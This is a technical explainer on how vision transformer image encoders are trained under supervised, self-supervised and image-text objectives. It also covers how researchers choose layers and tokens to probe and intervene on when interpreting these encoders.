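# Interpreting supervised, self-supervised and vision-language image encoders

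## How vision encoders are trained and what there is to inspect

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers) for other programs to use. A photo library can compare these vectors to search for images, a small classifier can use them to sort medical scans, and a multimodal language model (a chatbot that accepts pictures) processes them alongside the words of a question. Developers usually train the encoder once, at great expense, then freeze it and add a small network, called a head, for each task. Reusing the encoder saves a lot of computing, but a flaw in it can affect every system that relies on it.

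Encoders differ mainly in what they learn from. A supervised encoder learns to predict class labels that people assigned to images. A self-supervised encoder learns from images alone, using targets that the training program derives from them. A vision-language encoder is the image half of a model that learns to match images with their texts. All three can have the same architecture and number of parameters, but training determines what those parameters compute and therefore which inspection methods make sense.

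### One image through a vision transformer

The usual architecture is the vision transformer, or ViT. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues took a network designed for sentences and fed it pieces of an image in place of words. A common size is ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 is the width and height of each piece in pixels.

Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The ViT cuts it into a grid of 14 × 14 squares, which makes 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix $E$ maps every patch to a vector of 768 numbers, its patch token. (That both figures are 768 is an accident of this size; ViT-Large has 1,024 numbers per token.) The network then puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and serves to gather a summary. It also adds to each token a learned vector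 that marks its position. The result is a stack of 197 tokens, $z_0$, which passes through 12 layers of identical design:

$$z_0=[x_{\text{class}};\,x_1E;\,\dots;\,x_{196}E]+E_{\text{pos}}$$

$$z'_\ell=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

LN only rescales the numbers in each token. MSA is attention, and it is the one step in which tokens exchange information. Each layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. An attention head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values, with weights

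$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

For a fixed $i$, these weights sum to 1. Arranging them on the patch grid gives an attention map, which shows how strongly one token attends to each patch in a given layer and attention head. The MLP is a two-layer network that processes each token separately, expanding its vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden values and then reducing it back to 768.

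After the first layer, a patch token can contain information from anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid is not a reliable guide to what it represents. In some encoders, a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors carry information about the whole image. Newer models add a few empty tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead.

### Training on labels

In the supervised case a head turns the final class token $y$ into one score per class. With a linear head the score for class $k$ is $w_k\cdot y$, and training minimises the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class $c$ gets most of the probability:

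$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot y)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k\cdot y)}$$

Dosovitskiy's team trained Vision Transformers to classify images from ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used larger sets, up to Google's in-house JFT, which has 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

The loss depends only on the class token, which layer 12 updates using the patch tokens from layer 11. The patch tokens that layer 12 outputs don't affect the loss, so training never corrects them. Anyone who uses them as descriptions of the patches is relying on values that weren't trained toward any target.

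### Training on images alone

A self-supervised encoder needs a training target that comes from the image. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used the output of a second copy of the same network, whose weights change more slowly. Distillation is training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Their method, DINO, is called self-distillation because the teacher is a copy of the student.

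The program cuts several views out of one image, two large crops and a handful of small ones, and distorts their colours. The student processes all of them, the teacher only the large ones. A projection head on each network turns the class token into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs, and the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}=\sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,x_2^g\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\,x'\neq x}-P_t(x)^{\top}\log P_s(x')$$

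Here $V$ is the set of views, $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$ are the large crops, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's distributions. Given a crop of a dog's ear, the student has to produce the same distribution as the teacher does for a crop of most of the dog. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. When Caron's team copied the student's parameters to the teacher instead, training failed to converge.

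Both networks could satisfy this loss by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this collapse with two corrections to the teacher. Subtracting a running mean stops any one output from dominating but pushes towards a flat distribution. A low softmax temperature sharpens the distribution, so the two effects roughly cancel. Users discard the projection head after training. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) explains that the pressure to ignore differences between crops removes information from the final stages, and the vector just before the head retains more of it.

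DINO's loss, like the supervised one, acts on the class token. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, gave the patch tokens a target too. Their program hides some patches from the student, shows the teacher the complete view, and trains the student to predict the teacher's distribution for each hidden patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}=-\sum_{i} m_i\,P_t(u_i)^{\top}\log P_s(\hat u_i)$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is hidden and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is the patch in the complete view, and $\hat u_i$ is the same patch in the masked view. DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta's later encoders in this line, combine the two losses.

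The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, predicts pixels instead. It removes 75% of the patches, so that the encoder processes 49 of the 196, and a small second network, the decoder, fills in the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}=\text{mean over hidden patches of }(\hat x_i-x_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ stands for the patch's pixel values. The decoder goes in the bin afterwards.

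Whether an encoder is trained to predict features or pixels strongly affects what can be read from its layers. The standard test is a probe, a simple and usually linear head trained on a frozen layer to see what information it can read there. With ViT-L/16 encoders trained on ImageNet images without labels, a linear probe reached 81.0% ImageNet accuracy on iBOT, which predicts features, and 73.5% on MAE, which predicts pixels. When the whole encoder was fine-tuned on the labels, iBOT reached 84.8% and MAE 84.9%. The recipes differed and fine-tuning changes the encoder, so this comparison does not cleanly measure what the frozen layers held. The most likely explanation, though, is that MAE's encoder holds much that is useful for recognition in a form that a linear probe misses. MAE's decoder, which is discarded after training, also affects the probe's accuracy. He and colleagues found that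 cutting it from eight layers to one lowered that accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5% but left fine-tuned accuracy almost unchanged. They attribute this to the encoder's own last layers specialising in reconstruction when the decoder is shallow. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

### Why DINOv3 added Gram anchoring

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the combined recipe to 6.7 billion parameters. Classification from the class token improved throughout training, but segmentation from the patch tokens, which means labelling an image region by region, got worse after roughly 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth and local at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 they were full of high values on irrelevant patches. The patch tokens also grew steadily more similar to the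 class token. Their lengths stayed stable with registers, so unusually long vectors did not cause the decline.

Their remedy starts from an earlier checkpoint of the model, whose patch tokens were still good. Let $X_S$ be the matrix whose rows are the student's patch vectors for one image, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix from the earlier checkpoint. Multiplying such a matrix by its transpose gives the Gram matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of patches. The added loss is

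$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2$$

that is, the sum of squared differences between the two tables. Because only similarities enter, the vectors themselves can move, so long as patches that resembled each other before still do. The team switched this loss on after a million steps and replaced the reference checkpoint with the current teacher every 10,000 steps. Segmentation recovered within the first 10,000. A reference from step 100,000 or 200,000 worked about equally well; one from step 1,000,000, when the damage had set in, did harm.

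DINOv3's patch tokens are easier to inspect than those of a model trained equally long without the correction. But the tidiness of its similarity maps is partly a result of that training, so finding a tidy map is not much of a discovery on its own.

### Training on images and text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, both of which output vectors in one shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_j$ that of text $j$, each scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss pulls true pairs together and pushes all other combinations apart:

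$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to pick the right text for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each text. The scale $t$ is learned. CLIP uses batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step involves about a billion image-text combinations.

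After training on this scale, the model can classify images without a separately fitted classifier. The text encoder embeds the class names, and the resulting vectors replace the $w_k$ in a supervised head. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

Google's SigLIP, from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treats every combination as its own yes-or-no question. With $z_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and $-1$ otherwise,

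$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

SigLIP's bias $b$ starts at −10 in the paper's pseudocode (the printed equation gives $b$ the opposite sign), so an unrelated pair has an initial match probability of about 1 in 22,000. This is sensible because only about one in 32,000 image-text combinations in a batch is a true match. Adding a constant to all of CLIP's scaled similarities leaves its loss unchanged, so CLIP scores can be used to rank texts against one another but have no natural zero. SigLIP's loss does depend on the absolute level of its scores, so they can be converted to match probabilities. These probabilities may be inaccurate because web captions are noisy.

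Both losses act on one vector per image, and neither requires any individual patch token to match a text. The ViT versions of CLIP take that vector from the class token. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead follows SigLIP in using attention pooling, in which an extra block collects information from all the final tokens. It keeps a class token among that block's inputs because small models did better with one.

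### Names, queries, or neither

A heat map shows how much each image region contributed to a number that the model computes, so making one requires choosing which number to explain.

With a supervised encoder, it is easy to choose which score a heat map should explain. The encoder's head has an output for "ambulance", and people fixed the meaning of that output before training began. With a vision-language encoder, the inspector types "an ambulance" and the heat map explains the similarity between the image and the text. This is more flexible, but the result also depends on the text encoder, so a strange heat map may come from the wording.

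A self-supervised encoder has no named output to explain. DINO's projection head has outputs, about 256,000 in DINOv3, that work rather like classes during training, but they have no names and users normally discard them. Anyone inspecting the encoder therefore has to choose another number to explain, such as the output of a probe or the similarity to another image. The explanation is partly about that choice, which was not part of the encoder's training.

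The three types of encoder are not sharply separated. Siméoni and colleagues aligned DINOv3 with text after its main training, so users can query it in words through an added component. A supervised encoder loses its original class names when a developer replaces its head with one for a new task, which is how most people use these encoders.

### What lies open to inspection

For each image, a ViT-B/16 produces 144 tables of attention weights, one for each head in each layer, and each table is 197 × 197. The weights show which tokens each token drew information from. The information itself is in the value vectors, which an attention map does not show.

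Each layer outputs 197 token vectors of 768 numbers each. The vectors that the encoder finally outputs, for a patch or for the whole image, are called embeddings. One can measure how similar two vectors are, or fit a probe to them. A quick way to start is to find the three directions along which the patch tokens vary most and show each token's values along them as red, green and blue. *RADIO1D* (2026) does this for DINOv3 and finds smooth regions of colour that follow fur and leaves.

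A unit is a single coordinate, most often one of the 3,072 hidden numbers in a layer's MLP. The classic way to study a unit is to collect the images that give it the highest values and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the images fall into two or three unrelated groups, such as dog snouts and printed text, and the unit is called polysemantic.

A feature is a direction in a layer's vector space that responds to some property of images. Its strength in a token is the dot product of the token's vector with that direction. A unit is the special case where the direction runs along one axis. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find a large dictionary of features. However the encoder was trained, features and units have no names until someone inspects them.

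The last things to inspect are the outputs of a head, such as a probability of disease. They are closest to what a user cares about, and heat maps are the usual way to explain them. But the encoder may still contain information that one head doesn't use, and another head on the same encoder may use it.

### Encoders in use in late 2026

SigLIP 2 is the leading family of vision encoders inside multimodal language models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues introduced it in *SigLIP 2* (2025) as a multilingual successor to SigLIP with better localisation. Its variants take the first nine places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026). DINOv3 has a similar standing for work on image regions. *UltraBench 2* (2026) also tests DINOv3 as a general-purpose baseline on medical ultrasound, although it was pretrained on public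 Instagram posts. *PoseBench* (2026) still includes CLIP, the older DINO models and supervised classification among the standard comparisons.

In *Clipstral*, Csákány (2026) presented an open model on 30 November. It beats 13 others at retrieving images and videos by text, but on a test of small details in large images, every model scored within ten points of chance when given the full image. The test compared text queries with whole-image vectors, so the details may survive in the patch tokens, but querying the whole-image vector would miss them.

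Differences between these models are hard to attribute to their training objectives, as the specifications of four similar-sized encoders show. Most of these specifications come from *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

| Encoder | Training data | Patch side | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | about 142 million curated images | 14 pixels | self-distillation |
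| DINOv3-L | about 1.7 billion curated images, plus smaller sets | 16 pixels | distillation from the 6.7-billion-parameter model |
| CLIP-L | about 400 million image-text pairs | 14 pixels | contrastive loss |
| SigLIP 2-L | multilingual web images and text | 16 pixels | sigmoid loss, captioning, self-distillation, masked prediction |

No two models in the table differ only in their training objective, and SigLIP 2 combines text-supervised and self-supervised objectives. Resolution also affects scores: in the October ranking, a SigLIP 2 model scored 15.7 on questions about documents at 224 pixels and 24.6 at 384, with the same patch size and language model. So if DINOv3 gives cleaner maps than CLIP, text supervision may have little to do with it. Isolating the effect of the objective requires models trained for that purpose. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong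 and colleagues), for example, compares self-supervised and text-supervised models trained on the same two billion images.

Xu (2026) made the same complaint about multimodal models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* and trained a set of them from scratch on shared data. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well on visual questions as a pretrained one. If developers adopt this approach, some future encoders will be trained only on the objective of the whole model, with no labels, captions or image targets of their own, and so will belong to none of the three kinds.

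## Choosing which layer and which token to inspect

A vision transformer produces a new set of token vectors after every layer, too many to study them all closely, so it makes sense to start with the layer and token that the deployed head takes as input. Suppose a hospital's classifier computes a probability of disease from the class token after layer 12. The encoder affects that probability only through the token's 768 numbers, so two images with the same vector there must get the same probability, however much they differed at layer 6.

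Many multimodal language models take their image vectors from one fixed encoder layer, and *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) shows that the default layer is often not the best one. Finding out which layer a model uses may require reading its code. The version of Perception Encoder that Meta adapted for language models drops the last three of the original's 50 layers, so anyone who studies the original's final layer is looking at vectors that the adapted version never computes.

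Inspecting only the head's input is rarely enough, though. The class token has no location, so it can't show which part of the image a cue came from. Developers also attach new heads to a shared encoder, and some of these heads take patch tokens or the outputs of middle layers as input. A simple probe can also miss information at the encoder's output that it picks up easily a few layers earlier.

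### Whether information is present and whether the model uses it

A high probe score shows that information is present in a layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To find that out, one has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes. The standard method is activation patching. Run the network on a source image $s$ and a target image $t$, and at layer $\ell$ overwrite a chosen set $A$ of the target's tokens with the source's:

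$$\tilde h^{\ell}_{t,i}=\begin{cases}h^{\ell}_{s,i} & \text{if } i\in A\\ h^{\ell}_{t,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the source image's output, the copied tokens influence it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on one network. They fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/32 to count black shapes, from one to ten, on synthetic images in which each shape filled whole patches. The network counted correctly on every test image. They then compared pairs of images, for example an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed.

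| Token | Layers | Can a probe recover the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | early | poorly | yes, when it adds or removes a shape |
| Patch with a shape | middle | only weakly | yes |
| Patch with a shape | final | yes, above 90% | no |
| Class token | middle | yes, about 90% | no |
| Class token | final | yes | yes |

In the middle layers, copying a shape's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the shape's patch looked the same in both images. The token must already have carried some information about the total, yet a probe could barely recover the count from it. With three or four shapes, the copied tokens moved the answer in the right direction but often failed to restore the full count.

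The final-layer result for patches is partly due to the architecture. The head takes only the class token, so nothing in a patch token can reach the output after the last attention step. The class token has no effect in the middle layers, probably because later layers keep adding new information to it from the patches. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, and black squares on a grid are very different from X-rays. Still, one clear case is enough to show that probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much the model uses the information in a token.

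Large multimodal models have the same problem. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which a probe could extract spatial information. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction selectively affected spatial answers. In the part of BAGEL that processes images for understanding, even removing 16 directions harmed answers to control questions more than answers to spatial ones, because the spatial information was mixed with information the model needed for other tasks.

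### Six encoders and their best layers

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared the layers of six 12-layer ViT-B/16 models trained with different methods: a supervised model, CLIP, and the self-supervised models DINO, MAE, MoCo-v3 and BEiT. MoCo-v3 learns to match views of the same image and separate them from views of other images. BEiT predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch and, unlike MAE, has no separate decoder.

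The team tested every layer on four tasks without training anything. They used the class token to classify ImageNet images by their 20 nearest neighbours and to retrieve photographs of the same Oxford building. They used patch tokens to track an object's outline through a video and to find the same keypoint, such as an animal's ear, in a second image. The table gives each model's best score, with the layer in brackets.

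| Task | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MoCo-v3 | MAE | BEiT | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (%) | 83.79 (12) | 75.75 (12) | 76.06 (12) | 71.59 (12) | 45.19 (12) | 26.84 (8) | 0.10 |
| Retrieval | 0.45 (12) | 0.40 (12) | 0.37 (12) | 0.31 (12) | 0.15 (10) | 0.14 (8) | 0.02 |
| Tracking | 0.59 (8) | 0.60 (9) | 0.60 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 0.54 (12) | 0.58 (9) | 0.06 |
| Keypoints (%) | 28.56 (9) | 30.70 (8) | 28.28 (9) | 25.85 (9) | 22.74 (11) | 24.11 (8) | 1.32 |

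Performance on whole-image tasks mostly peaks at layer 12. BEiT is the main exception, probably because its last layers also have to act as a decoder. Keypoint matching peaks earlier in every model. One likely reason in the supervised encoder is that its training loss is not applied to the patch tokens that layer 12 outputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because DINO's loss is not applied to them either, yet DINO tracks objects best at layer 12.

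Walmer and colleagues also asked how well the vectors group by meaning when nobody supplies labels. They ran k-means clustering with 50 clusters on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and computed purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{c}\,|C_k\cap L_c|$$

where $C_k$ is the set of images in cluster $k$ and $L_c$ the set with label $c$. For class tokens, purity rose with depth in every model except BEiT. The supervised encoder scored highest, then CLIP, with DINO and MoCo-v3 close behind and the two reconstruction models last.

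They averaged the patch tokens inside hand-drawn outlines of objects and parts, then clustered the averages. The supervised encoder and CLIP were far ahead on whole objects. On parts, such as heads and wheels, the supervised encoder still led, but DINO and MoCo-v3 came close and both beat CLIP. Cluster purity for objects and parts peaked around layers 9 to 11, and earlier for BEiT. So the layer to inspect for object parts is a little before the last, even in CLIP, whose whole-image vector is excellent.

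The best layer also depends on how the vectors are extracted. Enlarging each image and processing it in tiles to get a finer grid of tokens raised the supervised encoder's tracking score from 0.34 to 0.59 and moved its best layer from 10 to 8. In a larger supervised encoder with 24 layers, the best layer moved from 19 to 13. A layer number taken from a paper is therefore only a starting guess unless the resolution also matches.

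### Why a vision-language encoder can get worse towards its output

In Perception Encoder, which has 50 layers and a contrastive loss, the gap between the best layer and the last is much wider. Bolya and colleagues froze the model and swept its layers on classification, language and spatial tasks. Performance on most language and spatial tasks peaked inside the network and then fell, often steeply, towards the output. The decline was smaller for tasks that resemble the training objective. The team also compared the best and last layers of other encoders on three spatial tasks:

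| Encoder | Tracking: best, last | Segmentation: best, last | Depth error (lower is better): best, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, 24 layers | 39.4 (layer 17), 37.1 | 39.4 (19), 38.3 | 0.366 (19), 0.397 |
| SigLIP, 27 layers | 48.7 (16), 36.3 | 40.1 (22), 38.3 | 0.339 (21), 0.369 |
| SigLIP 2, 27 layers | 51.4 (15), 45.3 | 44.0 (24), 42.9 | 0.306 (25), 0.329 |
| DINOv2-L, 24 layers | 58.7 (23), 58.2 | 47.3 (24), 47.3 | 0.297 (23), 0.308 |
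| Perception Encoder, 50 layers | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |

Using the last layer instead of the best one barely reduces DINOv2-L's performance. For the vision-language encoders, it reduces performance slightly on segmentation and, in most of them, a lot on tracking.

Bolya and colleagues argue that the last layers act as a decoder for the contrastive loss, turning general features into the single vector that has to match a text. In Perception Encoder, attention stays local up to layer 32. From layer 33 on, all tokens attend to a few background patches, which the team calls global tokens. These are probably the same as high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Tracking performance, which depends on matching patches directly, peaks at layer 32, just before the global tokens appear.

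That coincidence is good evidence in the case of tracking, but it explains less about depth and segmentation, which peak at layers 39 and 44, well inside the supposed decoder. The global tokens may even help there. The experiments do establish that the decline comes from the training objective and isn't inevitable in deep networks. When the team trained the encoder further on spatial targets, tracking then peaked at layer 50.

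The decline can also hide real differences between encoders. While developing their training recipe on a smaller model, Bolya and colleagues improved object detection from the best layer by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP. Detection from the last layer stopped improving after the first few changes, so a comparison of final layers alone would have missed the benefit of most of the recipe.

A separate test compared layers 41, 47 and 50 by connecting each to a language model with 3 billion parameters and training on a mixture of images, documents and video. The average scores were 76.9, 78.1 and 75.9, respectively. The encoder's own weights changed during this training, so the result doesn't measure what the frozen layers held. Nearly all of the gap between layers 47 and 50 came from questions about documents and charts, on which layer 47 scored 65.9 and layer 50 scored 56.6. On captioning,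 layer 50, the last layer, was the best of the three. These results favor inspecting layer 47 for misread labels and the last layer for bad captions.

### What training on hidden patches does to local detail

Self-supervised encoders look safer so far, because DINOv2's last layer does well on all three spatial tasks. But those tasks don't measure whether a patch token still contains the colour or texture of its patch. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training DINO on ImageNet at four sizes, with and without iBOT's masked-patch loss. Only the loss differs within each size, so the comparison isolates its effect, which most comparisons of public models can't do.

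One test took a crop covering a tenth of the image, enlarged it, and matched each patch of the crop to the most similar patch in the original. A match counted as correct if it lay inside the region the crop came from. With iBOT, last-layer accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points in ViT-Small and 16.9 in ViT-Base, but rose by 3.3 points in ViT-Large and 4.0 in ViT-Huge.

The other test measured appearance. A linear probe tried to predict six properties of each patch from its token, among them average colour, edge directions and fine texture. The score was the share of variance explained on new images:

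$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2}$$

Here the pattern reversed. In the two small models iBOT made little difference, and average colour and edges became slightly easier to predict from the last layer. In the two large models all six properties became harder to predict from the last layer, especially edges and texture in ViT-Huge. Predictions from some earlier layers improved slightly.

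So the last layer of a large encoder of this type can match patches well but still be a poor place to look for surface detail. Weng and colleagues found that Gram anchoring, the correction that DINOv3 applies to its patch similarities, does not reliably fix this. It raised last-layer matching from 24.8% to 30.1% in ViT-Base, but in ViT-Large it barely changed the appearance scores and did not consistently improve matching. All these models were trained only on ImageNet, so applying the result to DINOv3 itself, which was trained on over a thousand times as many images, is an extrapolation.

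### When the last layer is the right one

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) probed the class token of a supervised ViT-Base on 11 image sets, before and after fine-tuning the encoder on each set. Before fine-tuning, the last layers performed worse the further the images were from ImageNet, and middle layers held up better. After fine-tuning, the last layers were always best, so middle layers are not better in general.

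In November, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) refined this in a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 image sets, this time averaging the patch tokens. They tested each layer's output and eight locations inside the layer, such as the hidden values of the MLP. The best location was most often in the last layer. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv3, no other location beat the final output on flowers, pets or paintings, but the best location beat it by 7.0 points on quick line drawings.

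Across all the models, the gain from searching rose with the difficulty of the image set (a rank correlation of 0.87). As the team added more noise or blur to photographs, the best depth moved earlier. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the test images, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

The two studies conflict on whether to probe the MLP's hidden values in the last layers. In the March study, these were a poor choice when the images were unfamiliar. In the November study, the last layer's hidden values were the best fixed choice, beating that layer's output in 63.7% of cases. The most likely reason for the difference is that the March study used the class token, which the supervised loss shapes directly, while the November study used patch tokens. A recommendation about which layer to probe therefore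 needs to specify the token too.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, used an algorithm to choose three layers, joined their vectors, and trained a probe on the result. Three layers give a probe more features than one, so the fair comparison is with the last three layers joined. With a frozen DINOv2-Small on a dataset of car models, the last three gave 50.1% accuracy and the chosen three, which included layer 8 instead of layer 10, gave 60.1%. The probes trained for only 15 epochs, so some of that gap may reflect how quickly a probe learns from each layer. On a subset of ImageNet, the same comparison gave 94.1% and 94.2%, and for DeiT, an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, the last layer alone beat the chosen three.

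All this suggests that the last layer is a good choice when both the images and the task resemble the encoder's training. For a vision-language encoder, matching images to text is such a task. In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that retrieving videos by text worked best at or near the end of the network in the five models that could do it. But in classification and clustering, six of their seven models had a middle layer that beat the last one on at least one task.

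They also tried to find the best layer without labels, using measures of the vectors' geometry, but none did so reliably. The best measure estimates how many dimensions the vectors fill. Layers chosen with it scored on average 1.43 percentage points below the true best layer, compared with 2.49 for always taking the last layer. That is a modest improvement, and choosing layers with labelled examples still works better.

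### Choosing the token

The class token suits questions about the whole image if the training loss acted on it. MAE applies no loss to its class token, but a classifier using that token still labelled 45% of ImageNet images correctly in the 2022 comparison, so the token is worth testing even in MAE. SigLIP and Perception Encoder compare a text query with the attention-pooled vector, and a probe on a class token alone would miss part of what goes into that vector.

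For questions about a place in the image, the patch tokens at that place are the best ones to inspect. For questions about the whole image, a probe can use the class token, the plain average of the patch tokens, or a weighted average whose weights it learns. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares all three. Learned weights can find a small object that a plain average would dilute, but they also make the probe more powerful, so a high score is weaker evidence that the information was easily accessible. Any average of patches is best taken without the registers and the class token, as Odonnat's team did in November.

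Comparing tokens can also show how information moves. In Walmer's supervised encoder, the averaged patch tokens sorted images by class at earlier layers than the class token did. This fits the counting experiment, with evidence building up in the patch tokens first and reaching the class token later.

### A layer sweep, step by step

1. Write down the question, and the layer, token and image resolution that the deployed head uses.
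2. Collect labelled images from the place of use. Split them into training, validation and test sets by patient, camera or site, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
3. Run the frozen encoder once and save the vectors at a quarter, half, three quarters and the whole of its depth. Save the class token and the averaged patch tokens, plus single patches if the question is local.
4. Fit the same linear probe to each. Ridge regression is quick and stable. It finds the weights $W$ that minimise $\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, where $X$ holds the vectors, $Y$ the labels, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small.
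5. Run the controls described below.
6. Probe every layer around the peak. Choose the layer on the validation set and report its score on the test set.
7. Intervene at the chosen layer and at the head's input, and record the change in the head's output.

The simplest control replaces the vectors with random noise, as Walmer's team did. It shows what score is possible from the labels alone, which can be high if one class dominates. Huang and Chang used background patches as a baseline to test whether the count was specific to the tokens on the shapes.

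A control task is stricter. Suppose the question is whether a layer separates vehicles from animals. Give each type of object (bus, truck, cat, horse and so on) one of two labels at random, and keep that label for all images of the type, in training and testing alike. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising each type and storing its label. The difference

$$\text{selectivity}(\ell)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}(\ell)-\text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}(\ell)$$

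shows how much of the score depends on the real distinction. If it is close to zero, the layer tells buses from cats, but the grouping into vehicles and animals may be the probe's own work. Shuffling the labels image by image is a weaker check. It gives chance accuracy on new images whatever the layer contains, so it only catches errors such as test images leaking into the training set.

Small differences in accuracy between layers are usually noise. With 500 test images and 80% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, so scores of 80% and 81% don't show that one layer is better than the other.

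Interventions need a control too, since damaging any layer badly enough will change the output. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses a good one on a vision-language model that answers questions about diagrams. It replaces the vectors at positions where a probe did well with the layer's average vector, then does the same at randomly chosen positions. Only the extra loss in accuracy at the probe's positions is evidence that the model uses the information the probe found.

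### The sweep on three encoders

**A supervised encoder.** In a 24-layer ViT-Large whose head names the species in wildlife-camera photographs from the class token, the first place to inspect is the class token at layer 24, followed by layers 6, 12 and 18. As a rough guide, accuracy on a public set of such photographs in Odonnat's November study was 62.8% from the averaged patch tokens at the output, 66.3% from the MLP's hidden values in the last layer, and 67.2% from the best location anywhere in the network. The network holds slightly more information inside than at the output, and most of the gain is available in the last layer.

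However, this head can't use that gain. The last layer's MLP processes each token separately, so its hidden values for a patch affect only that patch's output, which the head doesn't take as input. To find what the head does use, researchers can copy the animal's patch tokens at layers 6, 12 and 18 into the model's run on a photograph of the same scene without the animal, and record the layer at which this stops changing the predicted species. Copying an equal number of background patches serves as the control.

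Suppose DINOv2-Large, a self-supervised encoder, supplies patch tokens to a robot that must tell whether one part is to the left or right of another. The head reads layer 24, but *Sophon* (2026) finds that direction is easiest to extract from layers 11 to 20, where a linear probe reaches about 85%. A first pass at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 would sample that range twice, and a second pass would probe every layer in it. The control task randomly assigns "left" or "right" to each pair of part types. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, the next step is to test it again on parts it has never seen.

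Whether DINOv2 "uses" direction depends on the head attached to it. For the robot head, the intervention should swap patch tokens between two mirror-image arrangements at a layer such as 15 and measure the head's output. If the probe succeeds at layer 15 but fails at layer 24, the developer can connect the head to layer 15.

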